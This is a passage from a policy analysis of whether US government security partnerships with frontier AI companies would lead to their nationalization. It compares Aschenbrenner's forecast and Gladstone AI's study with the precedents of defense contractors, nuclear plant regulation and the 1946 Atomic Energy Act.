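For foreign customers, the risk is that Washington may cut off a model they depend on. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. Customers may reasonably choose a slightly weaker model that they can run on their own computers over an American one that they might lose.

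Foreign governments are in a similar position. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to the news site PPC Land. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department put Mythos under export controls. A government that negotiates with an American company must therefore consider whether the US government will let the company keep its promise. If the company also shares unpublished discoveries with the NSA, the foreign government may want to know whether American spies will learn about flaws in its systems first.

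## Would a security partnership lead to nationalization?

A government that can delay a model's release or decide who works on it already has some of an owner's powers. Some critics of security partnerships fear that it would then acquire the rest. In the strict sense, nationalization means that the state owns a company or its assets. Under "soft" nationalization, the state makes the company's main decisions, but private shareholders still own it.

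### The argument, one step at a time

The argument that help with security ends in state ownership has four steps:

1. Security against the strongest states needs powers that only a government has.
2. A government that lends those powers will supervise how the company uses them.
3. Supervision will grow until officials control the company's staff, sites and releases.
4. Once officials control all of that, ownership is a formality.

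Whether companies need state powers is an empirical question. The evidence that they do is good for intelligence files and warnings of attack, but weak for most other security measures. This step in the argument would fail if there were good private substitutes for those powers, or if SL4 were accepted as good enough.

Some kinds of government help bring supervision almost by definition, while others don't. A company can't hold classified information without accepting the government's rules for storing it. But police who respond to a break-in at a data center don't then inspect the company's hiring, and an agency can issue unclassified warnings with no conditions.

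Most of the argument depends on a prediction that supervision will grow into control. Checking the locks at a data center doesn't give an official a say over which models the company sells. For that, the government would need a separate legal power or a company that gave in to informal pressure. It had both in 2026, but most of its legal power came from export and procurement law. Congress could make a shift from supervision to control less likely by limiting security officials to security matters and letting companies sue them if they went further.

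Owners collect the profits, bear the losses and can sell the business. A government that already controls the decisions it cares about therefore has less reason to buy the company. The claim that control makes ownership a formality is true only if "nationalization" includes government control without ownership.

Taking ownership is also harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a president can tighten export controls or use emergency economic powers without a vote in Congress, whereas nationalization would need one. President Truman seized the country's steel mills without one in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

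If, for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be 24 percent. But the steps might not be independent. A war or a disastrous theft could make Congress willing to take several at once.

### Aschenbrenner's joint venture

The best-known forecast of a state-led project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and to have a project under way by 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

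Aschenbrenner didn't think this had to involve literal nationalization. He imagined a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud providers and the government, and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Companies would go back to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. In a footnote, he said the plan would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons aren't allowed to possess a finished one.

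He gave several reasons for wanting a government in charge. He thought a chief executive with a superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the state, and he didn't trust startups to make hard safety decisions during a race. But he also wrote that security alone is, in some sense, "sufficient to necessitate the government project".

Aschenbrenner's evidence doesn't support that. A few lines earlier, he says that protecting AGI will take "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community", and lists extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a SCIF and physical protection for data centers. Defense contractors already work under clearances and in SCIFs, and shareholders still own them. He never explains why an AI company with this help would also have to merge with its rivals in a national project.

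Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a forecast, so we can compare it with events. Dubach did this in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which covers events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions Dubach examined had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones were neither. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to start a project.

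Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run into 2028, so he could still be right. Officials have become much more involved with the labs since May, but they have mostly improvised. In October, President Trump named four people to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. Fortune (2025) described his AI hedge fund as worth $1.5 billion, and a government that spent trillions on chips and power would enrich many of the companies an AI investor might own. This is a reason to be careful with his claim that the project is inevitable, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

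### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a national project could be run and what might ruin it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024, they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators.

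One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the data center. The data center's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris valued the data center at $2 billion and said that no widely used security assessment they knew of had considered this kind of attack.

The example is alarming, but it is a poor argument for a state project. They estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A company could easily afford that once it knew about the problem, and it could hire former operators to look for other problems.

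Outsiders can't check much of the study. Harris and Harris left most of their sources unnamed and blacked out many passages, some for good reason, because they described how to wreck a data center. They say Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, but the public cases they cite involve only a few companies.

Harris and Harris are more skeptical of a government-run project than their paper's title suggests. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run one well day to day. They suggest that the Department of Energy supervise from a distance, closely monitoring only security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while companies continue to build the models.

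Private investors would also keep paying for most of the work. Cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of what Congress allocates each year in discretionary spending. Harris and Harris would let investors profit from any model the project could sell safely, while the government paid for security and oversight. This is a strongly supervised partnership that wouldn't require confiscating shares.

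Harris and Harris have the most doubt about equipment. Baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power, work even when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of them, and an attacker who altered them could gain deep access to a data center. Most electrical substations also contain Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense was to control everything from the mine to the installed component, and they expect moving the supply chains to take years.

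This counts against the strong claim that only a state-run project would be enough. A government that took over the labs tomorrow would also take over their compromised servers and transformers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly warns against haste, because a careless or insecure central project might damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

Harris and Harris even disagree with Aschenbrenner about vetting. They consider the government's clearance process far too slow, and think a company with the right private providers could check backgrounds better and faster. That may be true of references and finances, but a private investigator can't search intelligence files. Harris and Harris think the state's essential contribution is spying on rival projects and disrupting them. Special forces operators and intelligence specialists repeatedly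 told them that ordinary security alone could not protect a national project.

### Would a national project start the race it was meant to win?

In international relations, "securitization" means that leaders persuade people that something threatens the nation's survival. People then accept measures they would normally reject, and may stop considering cooperation with the other side. Some critics think Aschenbrenner's forecast works this way. If American officials believe a race for superintelligence is unavoidable, they will prepare for one. Chinese officials will see the preparations and respond, and the forecast will come true partly because people believed it.

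Fortune gives this criticism some support by comparing the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. If the comparison is right, the essay was meant to change policy as well as predict it.

Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI has spread. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The original project is an uncomfortable model. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

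*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country lasting power over the others, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it by force before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would alarm other countries and might lead China to speed up its own work or threaten sabotage.

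Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, and cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They also say that China announced the plan within days of OpenAI's Stargate, a huge American data center program. Officials can't plan that much spending in a few days, so China probably intended to invest anyway, but the timing fits the critics' view that each country reacts to the other.

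Whether this objection applies to a security partnership depends on what the partners do. China would have little to complain about openly if an American agency checked a job applicant's name or warned a lab about a spy. A partnership that also tried to disrupt Chinese AI projects, as Harris and Harris want, would provoke Beijing much more. Beijing may struggle to tell the two apart, since the NSA works on both defense and attack. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that Beijing could come to see every tie between a lab and the government as part of an effort to contain China.

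### One project, one chain of command

Both sides of this argument worry about concentrated power, but they disagree about whether it is more dangerous when a government or a company holds it. Gibbons thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons often mislead, but accepts that a chief executive can release a dangerous model alone, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch. Aschenbrenner would rely on elections, courts and a military that refuses illegal orders, because these have restrained governments for centuries. He wrote that special arrangements for governing AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

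Secrecy would weaken those restraints. Most of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did Vice President Truman until he became president. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials of an AI project. Harris and Harris recognize that security requires limiting information to a small group, while oversight requires more people to know what that group is doing. They fear that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

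A security partnership would concentrate power less than nationalization, because several companies would still compete. Competition isn't a complete safeguard, since one company might pull far ahead. But rivals can publish evidence that the leader's model is unsafe, or hire staff who leave in protest. If a single project employed everyone with the relevant skills, staff who left would have no rival to join.

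A merger would also change what an attacker could steal or destroy. If three companies each have a 15 percent chance of losing their weights over two years, the chance of at least one theft is 39 percent, as in the earlier example. If they merged and the new project was no better defended, the chance would fall to 15 percent. The merger would then leave the country worse off only if a theft from the merged project did more than about 2.6 times as much damage as a theft from one of the separate companies.

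That could happen. The merged project would hold all three companies' algorithmic secrets and probably a better model than any of them could train alone. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that just pooling the country's computing power would probably make larger training runs possible about a year sooner. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) doubted that a national project would speed up progress much, because companies were already spending as fast as they could. Epoch AI's estimate is more persuasive because it concerns chips that rival companies already own but can't use together.

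Sabotage, however, is more likely to stop all the work if it is at one site. If an attacker had an independent 15 percent chance of disabling each of three sites, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.3 percent, compared with 15 percent for a single site. Spreading a merged project over several places might not help much. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between campuses would be too vulnerable, and agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide.

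One safety argument for a merger, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, is that a government could slow or stop AI development more easily if it had only one American project to deal with. That would be an advantage if officials wanted to stop, but they would be less likely to want that after creating a project to win the AI race.

### Defense contractors

The defense industry is the closest existing test of the nationalization argument. More than 10,000 of its sites operate under the government's clearance rules for staff and buildings. Lockheed Martin sells almost three-quarters of its output to the US government and has built some of the most secret aircraft in history, yet its shares trade on the stock exchange.

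The state also controls what the industry may sell. Since the late 1990s, Congress has barred exports of Lockheed's F-22 fighter, even to close allies. So supervision did grow into control of staff, sites and releases, which largely fits the argument. But even after decades, it has not led to government ownership.

The government doesn't need to own Lockheed, because it can get what it wants as a customer. It pays for the research, writes the specifications and can cancel the order. Private ownership also lets the government make suppliers compete. This works for Lockheed because the government is its main source of income. But for an AI company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users, a ban on selling its best model abroad would damage its main business.

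AI companies are moving toward this model anyway. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach expects them to become defense contractors faster than earlier companies did. He also notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label no American company had received before. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The government would have had little reason to do this if it were moving toward owning the company.

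### Nuclear power plants

Most American nuclear plants belong to private companies, which must defend them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It includes truck bombs, cyberattacks and a well-armed, well-trained group with help from an insider. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. A mock attacking force tests the guards at least once every three years.

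Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.13, owners of nuclear plants don't have to protect them against an attack by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or someone else. The rule dates from 1967, after an objector to a planned reactor near Miami argued that the reactor should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. Regulators decided that defending the country was the government's job.

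An AI company and the government could divide the work in the same way. The company would have to stop criminals, insiders and perhaps ordinary state operations, while the government would be responsible for stopping top-priority operations by the strongest states. This would make clear what the company had to pay for, and nobody could blame it for failing to stop attacks that were the government's responsibility.

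Soldiers can meet an armed attack on a reactor outside the fence, but spies steal weights from inside a company's network, so the government couldn't defend against them without some access to that network. A company may also not know for months whether an intruder worked for a criminal gang or a foreign state. The threat of retaliation is weaker too, because countries spy on one another's companies all the time, whereas an attack on a reactor might start a war.

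The NRC licenses the plants, keeps inspectors on site and can close them. In 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after operators had slept on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. The utility that ran the plant remained private. For an AI company, this is probably the more worrying precedent, because it shows how much control a regulator can exert without taking ownership.

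### The state monopoly of 1946

Congress did nationalize one technology, nuclear energy, on security grounds. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new government commission ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it. The Act banned private patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret as soon as anyone thought of it, with the death penalty for the worst disclosures.

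Even under this monopoly, the government hired outside organizations to run sites it owned. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb five years earlier, which weakened the case for secrecy. Other countries were planning nuclear power stations, and American companies wanted to build them too. The new law let them own reactors under license, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years and has kept its monopoly on weapons.

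### Why the outcomes differed

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Defense contractors | Nuclear plants after 1954 | Frontier AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the technology | The government | Largely the government | The government at first, then mostly utilities | Mostly private investors |
| Main customer | The military | The military | The public | The public |
| What the state controls | Nearly everything | Cleared staff, secure sites, exports | Licenses, security, operation | Exports, and some releases through pressure |
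| Who owns the business | The government | Mostly shareholders | Mostly shareholders | Mostly shareholders |

Money explains more of the pattern than the need for secrecy does. Contractors have held secrets as sensitive as any in the 1946 program and stayed private. But in 1946, the government had already spent about $2 billion on the bomb and owned the factories, so Congress mostly kept what the Army had built and had no investors to buy out or customers to upset.

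AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the people, the intellectual property and the investment are in the private sector. A government that wanted to repeat 1946 would have to buy or seize businesses that hundreds of millions of people use, and then persuade the researchers to stay.

Frontier companies most resemble nuclear utilities in their finances and customers, since utilities are regulated and sell to the public. They are more like defense contractors in what a spy could gain from them, because their technology, unlike a reactor, can be copied over the internet. The most likely outcome of a security partnership is therefore a mix of the two, a licensed company with cleared staff and some secret sites. The Cairo Review's article similarly predicts that the labs will remain private but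 depend on the state much as the defense industry does, and it describes soft nationalization as "already underway".

A company would look more like the atomic program if it stopped selling its best model and used it only for research or for the military. It would have fewer customers to protect it from nationalization and would depend more on the government for income. But its investors would still want to be paid, a problem Congress hardly had in 1946.

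### State ownership without a security partnership

Most of the pressure for public ownership in 2026 has had little to do with spying. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Trump was considering having the government take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies.

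Writing from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) called for the government to seize AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it might be better if a government built AGI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all such plans, including shareholdings, which it calls a "soft" form of nationalization. It favors taxing or regulating AI companies under general laws, and argues that under these plans officials would start choosing which companies and technical ideas deserved to succeed. That worry is reasonable for a large voting stake. But when the government took about 10 percent of Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters,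 so it can own part of a company without running it. Control doesn't require ownership either, since the NRC controls much of how nuclear plants operate without owning them.

Refusing government help in order to stay private might make nationalization more likely. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could finally trigger a government project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company without help has a 60 percent chance of suffering a disastrous theft, and that the chance of a state takeover is 40 percent after such a theft and 5 percent otherwise. The overall chance of a takeover is then 26 percent. Suppose a partnership cuts the chance of theft to 20 percent but doubles the chance of a takeover without a theft to 10 percent, because officials are now closer to the company. The overall chance falls to 16 percent. In this example, refusing help would be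 the better way to stay private only if the partnership raised the chance of a takeover without a theft above about 22 percent.

Even a disastrous theft might not lead the government to take over a whole AI company. Before September 11, 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening their passengers and hired private firms to do it. Two months after the attacks, Congress made screening a federal job but left the airlines in private hands. After a major theft, Congress could likewise put government guards and investigators into AI companies while leaving them privately owned.
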